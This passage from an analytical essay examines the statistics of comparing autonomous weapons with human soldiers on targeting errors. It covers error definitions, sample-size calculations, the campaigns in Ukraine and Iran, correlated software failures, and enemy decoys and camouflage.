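Drone crews choose their own targets, but comparisons of drones with piloted aircraft still show how counting bombs instead of strikes can mislead. Zenko and Wolf, of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that drone strikes were roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian than strikes by piloted aircraft. Their figure for the air campaign in Iraq and Syria, printed in the South China Morning Post, was one civilian death per 72 bombs dropped. But one strike can use many bombs, so dividing by bombs makes piloted aircraft look safer. When Just Security compared the campaigns per strike and over the same years, it found a civilian casualty rate 33% higher in Iraq and Syria, where piloted aircraft flew most of the strikes, than in the drone campaigns.

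That doesn't settle the matter in favour of drones, because the campaigns took place in different countries against different enemies. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* reports a comparison within Afghanistan by Larry Lewis, an analyst of civilian casualties. He found that drones and piloted aircraft did about equally badly per harmful incident, but that drones did about ten times worse per engagement.

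Friendly fire raises the same difficulty. In the 1991 Gulf War, American weapons killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24%. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993) notes that some analysts preferred to compare the 35 with the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed, which gives well under 1%. The 24% was high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. If they had killed more, the percentage would have been lower even with the same 35 friendly fire deaths.

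### Which deaths count as targeting errors

CNA (2018), an American military research organization, gives examples of wrongful engagements from recent wars. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Attacks on one's own side also count as wrongful engagements. Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" in December 2026. The new term covers only attacks on American or allied forces, so it does not include mistaken attacks on civilians such as the farmer.

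The opposite error is a missed target, when the weapon fails to attack something it should have attacked. Civilian deaths in an attack on a lawful target are different from both, because the weapon may have picked the right target and still killed people next to it. The attacker may have foreseen those deaths and accepted them as proportionate to the military gain. More often, according to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), the attacker did not know that the civilians were there.

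Casualty statistics usually mix these categories. Lewis and Ilachinski define the rate of civilian harm as the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by all strikes. In about half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, American forces had mistaken the civilians for the target, although they had assumed that such harm came from valid attacks with civilians nearby. A machine that never misidentified anyone and used the same bombs in the same places would have had a wrongful-engagement rate of zero, but it would have prevented only about half of the incidents counted in the civilian-harm rate.

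Measuring only wrongful engagements can leave out many civilian deaths, as an airstrike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows. An American aircraft dropped one guided bomb on a building from which two Islamic State snipers were firing. U.S. Central Command's *CJTF-OIR Completes Airstrike Investigation* (2017) says that explosives placed there by Islamic State then went off and the building collapsed, killing both snipers and 101 civilians sheltering inside. The military found that the strike complied with the law of armed conflict, according to U.S. Central Command's *Executive Summary of Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation* (2017). If so, it was not a wrongful engagement. Supporters of autonomous weapons need to count deaths like these if they claim that machines will kill fewer civilians, but not if they claim only that machines will identify targets better.

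Errors can also be hard to count. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026 and that all six crew members ejected safely. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired all three missiles. If the pilot decided on each shot separately, that would be three wrongful engagements, though perhaps all from one mistaken belief. Anyone comparing people with machines has to choose a rule for such cases in advance and apply it to both.

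### A lower error rate from firing less

A low wrongful-engagement rate can be a sign of good judgment or merely of reluctance to fire.

Suppose a machine scores each vehicle on how closely it resembles a target and attacks those above a threshold. Enemy vehicles tend to score higher than civilian ones, but the scores overlap. Raising the threshold spares more civilian vehicles but also more enemy ones. The invented figures below assume 1,000 enemy vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones. They also assume that the scores in each group follow a bell curve and that the two averages are three standard deviations apart.

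| Who decides | Enemy vehicles attacked | Enemy vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles attacked | Wrongful share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, low threshold | 841 | 159 | 228 | 21% |
| Machine, medium threshold | 691 | 309 | 62 | 8% |
| Machine, high threshold | 500 | 500 | 13 | 3% |
| Machine, very high threshold | 309 | 691 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Soldiers | 800 | 200 | 80 | 9% |
| Machine, set to miss as many as the soldiers | 800 | 200 | 155 | 16% |

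The machine is equally good at telling vehicles apart in every row. At the high threshold it attacks 13 civilian vehicles where the soldiers attack 80, which its makers could advertise as an 84% reduction. But it also lets 300 more enemy vehicles through. When the threshold is set so that it stops as many enemy vehicles as the soldiers do, it attacks nearly twice as many civilian vehicles as they do.

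A fair test can hold the share of missed targets constant and compare wrongful engagements, as the last two rows do. It can also report both error rates at every threshold as a trade-off curve. If the machine's curve is better than the soldiers' everywhere, the machine is better at distinguishing targets. If the curves cross, the answer depends on how many missed targets one would accept to spare a civilian, which more data can't determine.

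Soldiers also have a threshold for firing, and their orders can move it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition controlled the air so completely that it could accept very restrictive rules about firing on aircraft. No coalition aircraft was shot down by friendly fire, though the Office of Technology Assessment thought the rules might have made the air force less effective. It also warned that safeguards against friendly fire save lives at first, but beyond some point they lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire.

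By contrast, Hawley describes a culture among the Patriot crews of 2003 of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, when almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British. The question is fair, but a ban on shooting at aircraft might not have helped, because the Patriots had misidentified both planes as missiles. The crews would also have had to hold fire on some apparent missiles, and a real one might then have got through.

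The Defense Science Board reported that the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. That count shows no missed targets, but it covers only ballistic missiles. Victoria Samson, a defence analyst quoted in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), said the Patriots could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. A count of missed targets therefore needs a clearly defined exposure, just as a count of wrongful engagements does.

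### Rare strikes that kill many people

Even a fair count of errors treats a strike that kills one person like a strike that kills a hundred. This is less of a problem for cars, because the number of people a crash can kill is limited. The U.S. Department of Defense's weapons guidelines are meant to minimize both the probability and the consequences of failures, and the consequences can be much harder to measure.

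Suppose, again for illustration, that 99% of strikes harm no civilian, 0.9% kill two and 0.1% kill fifty. The share of harmful strikes is 1%, and the average is 0.068 deaths per strike. To estimate either figure to within 20% at 95% confidence, the number of strikes needed is:

*n* = (1.96 / 0.2)² × variance / mean²

For the share of harmful strikes, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99, which gives about 9,500 strikes. For deaths per strike, the variance is about 2.53:

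*n* ≈ 96 × 2.53 / 0.068² ≈ 52,600 strikes

The second figure is more than five times the first because one harmful strike in ten kills fifty people, and those strikes account for 74% of the deaths and nearly all of the variance. A trial of 1,000 strikes has a 37% chance of including none of them, in which case the average would appear to be about 0.018 deaths per strike, roughly a quarter of the true value. Both figures are for measuring one weapon and assume that investigators find every death. Comparing two weapons would usually require more strikes.

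Measuring the average number of deaths per strike takes more strikes when the worst ones kill more people. If the deadliest strikes were ten times rarer and killed five hundred people instead of fifty, the average would stay the same, but measuring it would take about 520,000 strikes.

A single strike can substantially raise a campaign's count of civilian deaths. Before the US military announced its findings on Mosul, its official count was 396 civilians killed in nearly three years of bombing in Iraq and Syria, according to Pulse Nigeria's *US probe finds more than 100 civilians killed in Mosul air strike*. The investigation attributed 105 deaths to one bomb, including some outside the building it hit, which raised the total by more than a quarter. An estimate of deaths per strike made the day before that bomb fell would have been well below the later figure, even if the method was sound.

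The worst errors by autonomous weapons may be deadlier than the worst errors by people. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a person who has to approve each attack can stop a malfunctioning weapon after its first mistake. An autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Scharre accepts that it might still do better than people under normal conditions. It could then make fewer mistakes than soldiers but kill more people by mistake, and a trial of a few thousand strikes might well end before the first disaster.

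## How many engagements would be needed

Suppose an army compares what share of people's and a machine's engagements are wrongful, when both miss the same share of targets. The number of engagements needed to tell whether the machine makes fewer mistakes depends mainly on how often people err and how much better the machine is. The error rates in these calculations are illustrative, because good measurements of the human rate are lacking.

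### The calculation

If errors are rare and the tester already knows the human rate, the number of engagements required is approximately:

*n* = (*z*ₐ√*p*₀ + *z*ᵦ√*p*₁)² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Here *n* is the number of engagements the machine must carry out, *p*₀ is the human error rate per engagement and *p*₁ is the machine's true rate. The constants are the same as for cars, with *z*ₐ at 1.645 for 95% confidence and *z*ᵦ at 0.842 for 80% power. The tester can't know *p*₁ before the trial, so the formula shows how many engagements the trial needs if the machine is as good as its makers hope.

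If people make one wrongful engagement in 100 and a machine makes 20% fewer, or one in 125, the formula gives about 14,400 engagements. In that many engagements, people would make 144 wrongful ones on average, and chance would typically move the count by 12, the square root of 144. For 95% confidence, the tester sets the pass mark at 124, which is 1.645 times 12 below 144. The machine would make 115 wrongful engagements on average, give or take about 11, so it would fall below the pass mark 80% of the time.

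The table gives the number of engagements for other cases. The formula uses a bell-curve approximation that is unreliable for very large improvements, so the last row comes from an exact Poisson calculation.

| How much lower the machine's error rate is | People err once in 100 | People err once in 1,000 | People err once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240,000 | 2.4 million | 24 million |
| 20% | 14,000 | 140,000 | 1.4 million |
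| 50% | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 90% | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |

If the human error rate is ten times lower, the trial needs ten times as many engagements. It must be long enough that people in the machine's place would be expected to make about 144 errors to show a 20% improvement, 20 to show a 50% improvement and fewer than five to show a 90% improvement. In the 470-engagement trial, the machine passes if it makes no more than one wrongful engagement. A machine with an error rate 90% lower than people's would pass 92% of the time, but one with a rate 50% lower would pass only 31% of the time.

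The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for cars gives lower figures, because it puts the machine's rate under both square roots. This understates how much luck could help a machine that is no better than people. For people who err once in 100 engagements, their formula gives about 12,400 engagements for a 20% improvement, which is close enough, but 1,200 for a 50% improvement and only 76 for a 90% improvement. Soldiers who err once in 100 engagements would get through 76 without a mistake 47% of the time, so a clean record of that length would be very weak evidence that a machine is safer.

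An army might settle for a weaker claim. To show that a weapon errs less than once in 100 engagements, 300 without an error are enough, though a weapon that errs once in 200 would pass this test only 22% of the time. Showing non-inferiority with a 20% margin, meaning that the machine makes less than 20% more errors than people, takes about 4,100 engagements if the machine makes 20% fewer errors than people. If it is only as good as people, this takes about 17,000 engagements, more than are needed to show that a machine that makes 20% fewer errors is superior.

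### When the human rate is uncertain too

All of these figures assume the human error rate is known. Kalra and Paddock made the same assumption for cars and called their results optimistic for that reason.

If the army has to estimate both rates, and observes equal numbers of human and machine engagements, each side needs about:

*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Showing a 20% improvement on an error rate of one in 100 engagements takes 6.2 × 0.018 / 0.002², or about 28,000 engagements by people and another 28,000 by machines. As with the dice, the total is about four times what would be needed if the human error rate were already known. A 50% improvement takes about 3,700 engagements on each side, and a 90% improvement takes a little over 900.

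A long machine record can't make up for a short human one. Reliable findings on 13,000 human engagements would be slightly too few to show a 20% improvement with the usual statistical power, even if the machine's record were endless. With findings on 100,000 human engagements, the machine would need about 17,000. Armies have fought plenty of engagements, but recording which ones were mistakes is much harder than recording car crashes.

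### Engagements and miles

The largest figure in the table is 24 million engagements, while RAND's estimates for cars ran to billions of miles. The difference comes from how rare the errors are. In 2013, American drivers killed one person for every 92 million miles. If soldiers made one wrongful engagement in 92 million, showing a 20% improvement would take about 13 billion engagements, the same as the number of miles for cars.

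Autonomous weapons would need as many engagements as cars need miles only if human targeting errors were as rare per decision as road deaths are per mile. The few available figures suggest that they are much more common, at least per engagement. For the American Patriots and their crews in the 2003 war, the rate was 18%. Showing that a new system improved on that rate by 20% would take about 660 engagements, and showing a 50% improvement would take about 95. (At rates this high, each rate under a square root has to be multiplied by one minus itself.) Even 95 engagements is almost nine times as many as the American Patriots fought in that war.

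Changing the unit of exposure doesn't change the length of the trial. If fifty civilian vehicles pass through a weapon's field of view for every attack it makes, an error rate of one in 100 attacks is one in 5,000 civilian vehicles. Showing a 20% improvement would then take 720,000 civilian vehicles instead of 14,400 attacks, but that many vehicles would pass through the weapon's field of view during those attacks.

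The comparison needs more engagements if it counts only the worst errors. If one engagement in 100 is wrongful, and one wrongful engagement in 100 kills dozens of people, then such disasters happen once in 10,000 engagements. Showing that a machine causes 20% fewer of them would take 1.4 million engagements.

### The strikes on Iran

American forces carried out 13,000 strikes on Iran over 38 days in 2026, according to Pentagon data cited in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports more than 13,000 targets struck over the same period. The number of engagements may have been higher.

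These engagements were not autonomous, because under current American practice a person still makes the final decision to attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The military used Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's model Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that the two systems generated and prioritized about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An intelligence official cited by Steckler said that image-recognition software had already raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

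The campaign could therefore supply a baseline for people working with software, if investigators established which strikes were mistakes. It also shows what a campaign of that size could reveal about an autonomous weapon. Imagine that such a weapon had made the same 13,000 attacks and that the human error rate was known:

- If people err once in 100, they would have made 130 errors, and the campaign could show an improvement of about 21% or more.
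- If people err once in 1,000, they would have made 13 errors, and the machine would have to be about 64% better for the campaign to show it.
- If people err once in 10,000, they would have made one or two errors. Even a perfect machine could not show that it was better, because people would have got through the campaign without an error 27% of the time.

These are the most favourable figures, since they assume that each strike is an independent case.

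### Drone hits in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone units record far more attacks than the American campaign did. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results* gives 819,737 video-confirmed hits on Russian targets in 2025. Nearly 240,000 were on soldiers, 62,000 on light vehicles, 29,000 on heavy vehicles and 32,000 on other drones. The 2026 total passed one million by mid-July, according to the ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). The monthly count rose from about 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June.

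At the June pace, 14,000 hits would take about two days. Even the 1.4 million engagements needed to show a 20% improvement on an error rate of one in 10,000 would take seven months.

The number of engagements differs from the number of hits because drones often miss or crash on the way. A drone that crashes in an empty field has neither hit its target nor wrongly attacked anyone. Steckler cites a 2025 finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. If each of the 2025 hits had needed its own drone, there would have been between four and eight million attempts at the lower success rate and a little over one million at the higher one. The true figure is hard to determine because units used drones both with and without AI-assisted navigation, and some drones can attack more than once.

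The count also leaves out the errors that a comparison would need. Units earn points for each verified hit on a Russian target and can exchange them for new drones and other equipment. Crews therefore have a good reason to submit video of a destroyed truck, but none to submit video of an attack on a farmer's van. The total can show that there have been enough attacks for a comparison, but not how many were wrongful.

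### Who chose the targets

The ministry's totals do not separate autonomous attacks from others, so there is no official figure for the autonomous share. Other sources show that software has quickly taken over the last part of the flight, but people still mostly choose the target.

Ukraine contracted for nearly two million drones in 2024. The analyst Kateryna Bondar could identify only about 10,000 that definitely used AI guidance, less than half of one percent (Breaking Defense, 2025). By about autumn 2025, Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* described AI guidance as "fairly standard issue" on first-person-view drones, which are small and flown by a pilot through a video link. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

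With this kind of guidance, the pilot usually picks out an object, such as a truck, and the software steers the drone towards it even if Russian jamming cuts the video link. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping the MilTech War* that the software takes over for the final few hundred metres, and they compare it to an aircraft's autopilot. Since the pilot has chosen the truck, the drone is not an autonomous weapon. Even a million such hits would provide very little evidence of how well software chooses targets, because they would only show how well it follows them.

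There were technical reasons to leave the choice to people. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person, but that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, was an unsolved problem. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could see. A drone developer in the same article thought both sides were already capable of full autonomy but did not use it widely.

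The Hornet, an American-made munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres, may be an exception. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites an unnamed defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and attack targets by itself. The source did not say how often the Hornet chose a target that nobody had picked beforehand, and "AI targeting" could also mean that it recognized a target its operators had chosen. A few weeks earlier, Steckler stated that every uncrewed system in the war still needed at least one human pilot.

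If most Hornet attacks were autonomous, there would be at least 5,000 autonomous attacks in three months. At that pace, Ukraine would have enough attacks to show a 50% improvement on a known human rate of one in 100 within about five weeks, and a 20% improvement within about nine months. It would also need to know what each Hornet hit, including those that lost contact before the end of the attack.

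The clearest public report of autonomous attacks on people involves only ten drones. Small Wars Journal relates a Ukrainian drone developer's account of a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks. Ukraine has not confirmed the account. Even if all ten drones had attacked lawful targets, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

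### Live test firings

Armies also fire weapons on test ranges before accepting them. Guided missile tests usually involve no more than a few dozen live firings, because each one destroys an expensive missile. Thirty firings without a wrongful engagement would show that the error rate is below about 10%, and a hundred would show that it is below about 3%. Soldiers who err once in 100 engagements would get through thirty without an error 74% of the time. Tests this small can reveal that a weapon often picks the wrong target, but they can't show that it picks better than a competent person.

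Cheap drones make large tests more affordable. Steckler gives the price of one Ukrainian AI guidance module as $300, so the modules for 2,000 live attacks would cost $600,000, not including the drones. Most armies could afford that, but attacks on a test range may not resemble attacks in a war.

### Where engagements are plentiful and where they are scarce

Robert Marks's remark that few wars are available for testing applies much more to some weapons than to others. In July 2026, Ukraine shot down more than 48,000 small tactical drones but only ten ballistic missiles of the Iskander and KN-23 types, according to *Ukraine’s air defence forces destroyed over 5,300 aerial targets and 48,000 drones* (2026). If people are known to err once in 100 engagements, it would take 470 engagements to show a 90% improvement on them and 14,000 to show a 20% improvement. The table shows how long it would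 take to accumulate each number at recent rates, counting each strike, hit or launch as one engagement. People controlled most of these attacks, so the figures show how often there are opportunities for autonomous engagements, not how many have taken place.

| Kind of attack | Recent volume | Time to reach 470 | Time to reach 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone hits on Russian targets | 200,218 in June 2026 | under 2 hours | 2 days |
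| Tactical drones shot down over Ukraine | more than 48,000 in July 2026 | 7 hours | 9 days |
| American strikes on Iran | 13,000 in 38 days | a day and a half | 6 weeks |
| Hornet munitions used by Ukraine | more than 10,000 in three months | 4 days | 4 months |
| Shahed-type attack drones shot down | 3,656 in July 2026 | 4 days | 4 months |
| Kh-101 cruise missiles shot down | 111 in July 2026 | 4 months | more than 10 years |
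| Iskander and KN-23 ballistic missiles shot down | 10 in July 2026 | 4 years | nearly 120 years |

Drones that shoot down other drones look like the best place to gather evidence. Targets are plentiful. Euromaidan Press' *From 27,711 to 40,438 in two months* (2026) reports that Ukraine had destroyed 195,000 Russian fixed-wing drones since January. The interceptors are also close to full autonomy. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes a combat trial in which one of them automated 95% of the process between its launch and the destruction of a Shahed. If Ukraine automated the operator's last click, it could have thousands of autonomous engagements within weeks. These would provide evidence about recognizing drones in the sky, where there are few civilians to mistake for a target, but little about recognizing soldiers in a village.

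Small attack drones are just as plentiful, and their targets include people and vehicles, so wrongful engagements are a more serious danger. An army could easily arrange a large trial only if it were willing to let thousands of drones select targets before it knew how often they select the wrong ones.

Other weapons fall in between. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports that open-source trackers had recorded about 2,800 strikes by the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, through mid-2024. If those had been autonomous engagements with known results, they would have been enough to show a 50% reduction in an error rate of one in 100, but not a 20% reduction.

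Attacks on warships are rare because there are few warships. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that Ukraine disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with naval drones, missiles and aircraft. That changed the war at sea, but a fleet has only dozens of ships.

Defence against ballistic missiles is even rarer in the table, though the July figure may be unusually low. *Ukrainian air defence intercepted over 5,300 aerial targets during large-scale attacks* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) mentions a shortage of interceptors for these missiles that month. Ten engagements a month would add up to 1,200 over a decade of war. If people err once in 100 engagements, that is enough to show an improvement of about 60%. If they err once in 1,000, even a perfect record would not show that a machine was better, because people would have a 30% chance of making no errors in the whole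 decade.

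## Whether one engagement predicts the next

The sample sizes for engagements are valid only if each engagement's outcome is independent of the others, like rolls of a die, and the recorded engagements took place in the same conditions as future ones. Road traffic comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, but war often meets neither.

### How many separate cases

Suppose analysts misread satellite images and list twelve grain stores as missile depots, and aircraft then bomb all twelve. The twelve wrongful engagements all result from one mistake. Similarly, twelve correct strikes from one good list are weaker evidence of skill than twelve correct strikes from twelve different lists.

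Survey statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the cases observed. If *n* cases come in groups of *m*, and any two cases in a group have a correlation of *r*, then:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is 0, the cases are independent and each one counts separately. When *r* is 1, every case in a group turns out the same way, so the whole group counts as one case.

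The 13,000 American strikes on Iran may have come in groups that shared the same intelligence. If, for illustration, each group had 100 strikes and the correlation within groups was 0.05, the effective sample size would be 13,000 / 5.95, or about 2,200. The smallest improvement over people that a test could detect would then be about 48%, compared with 21% for 13,000 independent strikes, assuming people err once in 100 engagements. A tester who ignored the grouping would pass a machine no better than people about a quarter of the time, instead of 5%.

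A correlation of 0.05 may sound negligible, but it is substantial when errors are rare. If 1% of strikes are wrongful, it means that one wrongful strike in a group raises the chance for each of the others to about 6%. The result is sensitive to this number:

| Correlation within groups of 100 | Effective sample size of 13,000 strikes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,500 |
| 0.05 | 2,200 |
| 0.2 | 625 |
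| 1 | 130 |

More strikes from the same groups add little information. If each of the 130 groups had 1,000 strikes instead of 100, the total would be 130,000, but at a correlation of 0.05 the effective sample size would rise only from about 2,200 to 2,550. It could never exceed 2,600, the number of groups divided by the correlation.

### One program in every weapon

Weapons that run the same software can form a much larger group, because a software flaw in one weapon probably exists in every identical weapon, as Scharre points out. He gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed the problem, even though it was predictable that an F-22 would eventually cross the date line. The eight failures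 gave little more information about the software than one would have.

Shared faults can make a short record misleading. Suppose people err once in 100 engagements and a machine errs once in 200 on ordinary days. But on one day in 100, some unusual condition makes every copy of the machine attack the wrong things all day. The machine's long-run error rate is then about one in 67, or 50% higher than people's. A 38-day campaign would still have a 68% chance of ending without such a day, and the machine would then appear to make half as many mistakes as people.

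Sending more weapons wouldn't help, because they would all operate on the same 38 days. The zero-failure bound requires about 300 days without a shared failure to show that such failures happen on fewer than one day in 100.

In practice, somebody would probably notice the failure that day, and the harm would depend on how quickly they could stop it. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has in mind, whereas the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault, each could hit only one wrong target, but the Harpy would have much longer to find one, and its operators might be unable to recall other Harpies already in the air. A drone carrying several missiles could do more damage. Scharre therefore wants armies to consider the total harm that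 all weapons of one type could do if they failed together.

He thinks people are much less likely to fail in this way. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake.

### Accidents from small failures

Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". It applies to systems whose parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee and where one failure quickly leads to another. Small failures in such systems will eventually combine into a serious accident, and designers can't list all the dangerous combinations beforehand.

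Perrow's standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling didn't work because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. Then a second valve stuck open and its indicator light failed too, all within 13 seconds.

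Scharre sees the same pattern in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Before the British Tornado was hit, the software misidentified it, the system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves failed, and the operator accepted the software's answer. Crews then kept their Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches. Nine days later, one battery detected a nonexistent missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator either forgot or did not know that the battery was set to fire automatically, and switched it from standby to ready. It immediately launched an interceptor, which hit an American F/A-18. Investigators could not establish why the interceptor hit the aircraft.

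The Patriots' error rate was two in 11 engagements. Scharre thought that the conditions behind one error, the Tornado shootdown, could easily have recurred, but that those behind the other, the F/A-18 shootdown, probably would not have. The rate combines both kinds of error, so even a correct count is a poor predictor of the error rate in the next war.

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, compares Perrow's theory with a more optimistic one. Aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers do dangerous work with fewer accidents than one would expect, partly by reducing the variation in how people act. This can be true even if Scharre is right that human variety is a protection, since uniform behaviour can reduce the number of errors while making the remaining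 ones more likely to happen together. UNIDIR doubts that a carrier crew's methods would work for weapons that operate largely without human oversight.

### Better overall and worse in towns

Even independent cases can mislead if they come from the wrong places. Suppose people and a machine each carry out 10,000 engagements, mostly in open country, with these invented results:

| Terrain | Engagements on each side | Wrongful, by people | Wrongful, by the machine |
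|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 45 (0.5%) |
| Towns | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 110 | 85 |

The machine makes 23% fewer mistakes than people overall, but twice as many in towns. If the fighting moved so that half the engagements were in towns, people would make 150 mistakes in 10,000 engagements and the machine would make 225. The machine makes fewer mistakes overall only when towns account for less than a fifth of the engagements.

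An army can avoid this problem by testing each setting separately, but that takes a lot of data. Three kinds of terrain, four kinds of target and two sensors make 24 combinations. Showing a 20% improvement on a human error rate of one in 100 would take 14,400 engagements for each combination, or about 350,000 in total, even if they were spread evenly. If one combination came up only once in 1,000 engagements, the army would need 14.4 million engagements to see it 14,400 times.

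With 24 tests, a machine that was no better than people in any setting would also have a 71% chance of passing at least one by luck. An army that planned to use the weapon wherever it passed would need a stricter pass mark, which would require about 33,000 engagements for each combination.

Insurers face a similar problem when a robotaxi company enters a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities. The rates, which include crashes that were not Waymo's fault, ranged from 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. The Austin figure may be too high, because Jang estimated each city's recent mileage from its share of Waymo's total to date, which would understate the mileage in a newer market. But San Francisco's rate was also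 more than twice Phoenix's.

Jang tested whether data from three of the cities could predict the crash rate in the fourth. A model that assumed one rate for all cities did far worse than models that let the rate differ by city while still using data from the others. Jang then estimated crash rates for three cities without using any local crash records. The top of the 95% range was about 19 times the bottom for Denver, nearly 60 times for Boston and about 250 times for Miami. The estimates are too low because they leave out the effect of the software version, but the width of the ranges shows how little the model could predict about a new city.

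Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar streets and numbers of pedestrians. The idea is sensible, but four cities were too few to show whether it helped. Simulations suggested that it would take about twelve cities, and that more miles in the same four would not be enough. For predicting what happens in a new city, 116 million miles amount to about four cases. For a weapon, the equivalent of a new city might be a new front or a new enemy, and few weapons will have a record from twelve of those.

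### Enemies who look for errors

Robert Marks warns that an enemy will look for conditions that a weapon's designers missed. This also matters for the statistics, because the enemy can then create those conditions on purpose.

Suppose a weapon errs once in 1,000 engagements, always because of an unusual pattern of light and shadow. If the enemy discovers the pattern and reproduces it in 5% of engagements, the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%. The original figure was accurate only while the pattern occurred by chance.

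Russia seems to be trying something like this with its trucks. Many now have black-and-white stripes or swirling patterns, which Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, likens to the dazzle camouflage of the First World War. Experts think the paint may be meant to disrupt AI-assisted targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). In Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that a painted truck no longer looks like the images used to train the software. Ukraine could retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, but Russia could then change the paint. This explanation doesn't show how many trucks the paint has saved.

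Disguised trucks mainly cause the software to miss targets. To catch more of them, developers might train it to accept a wider range of vehicles as targets or lower its threshold for attacking. Either change could lead to more wrongful engagements of civilian trucks.

Russia also uses decoys. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported in November that Russia had placed mannequins in trenches. *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, says the mannequins are meant to distract drones that use machine vision. Since 2024, Russia has also sent unarmed drones alongside armed ones. The unarmed drones carry a lens that makes them look like armed Shaheds on radar, and Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports that they made up half of the swarms.

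An attack on a mannequin is technically a wrongful engagement, although it only wastes a weapon and hurts nobody. A fair comparison would count such attacks separately, because otherwise the error rate would depend on how many mannequins the enemy had put out.

An enemy who captures a weapon may be able to find its weaknesses without waiting for a battle. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage. With a working copy, engineers could test thousands of disguises in a workshop and use whichever fooled the software. The same disguises would probably work against every drone running it.

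Jamming can also prevent operators from seeing that a weapon is failing, or from stopping it. Accidental interference probably caused the false missile detection that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, but an enemy could try to create a false target deliberately. UNIDIR adds that commanders may not want their own weapons to be too predictable, because predictable weapons are easier to counter. But tests are more informative when a weapon behaves predictably.

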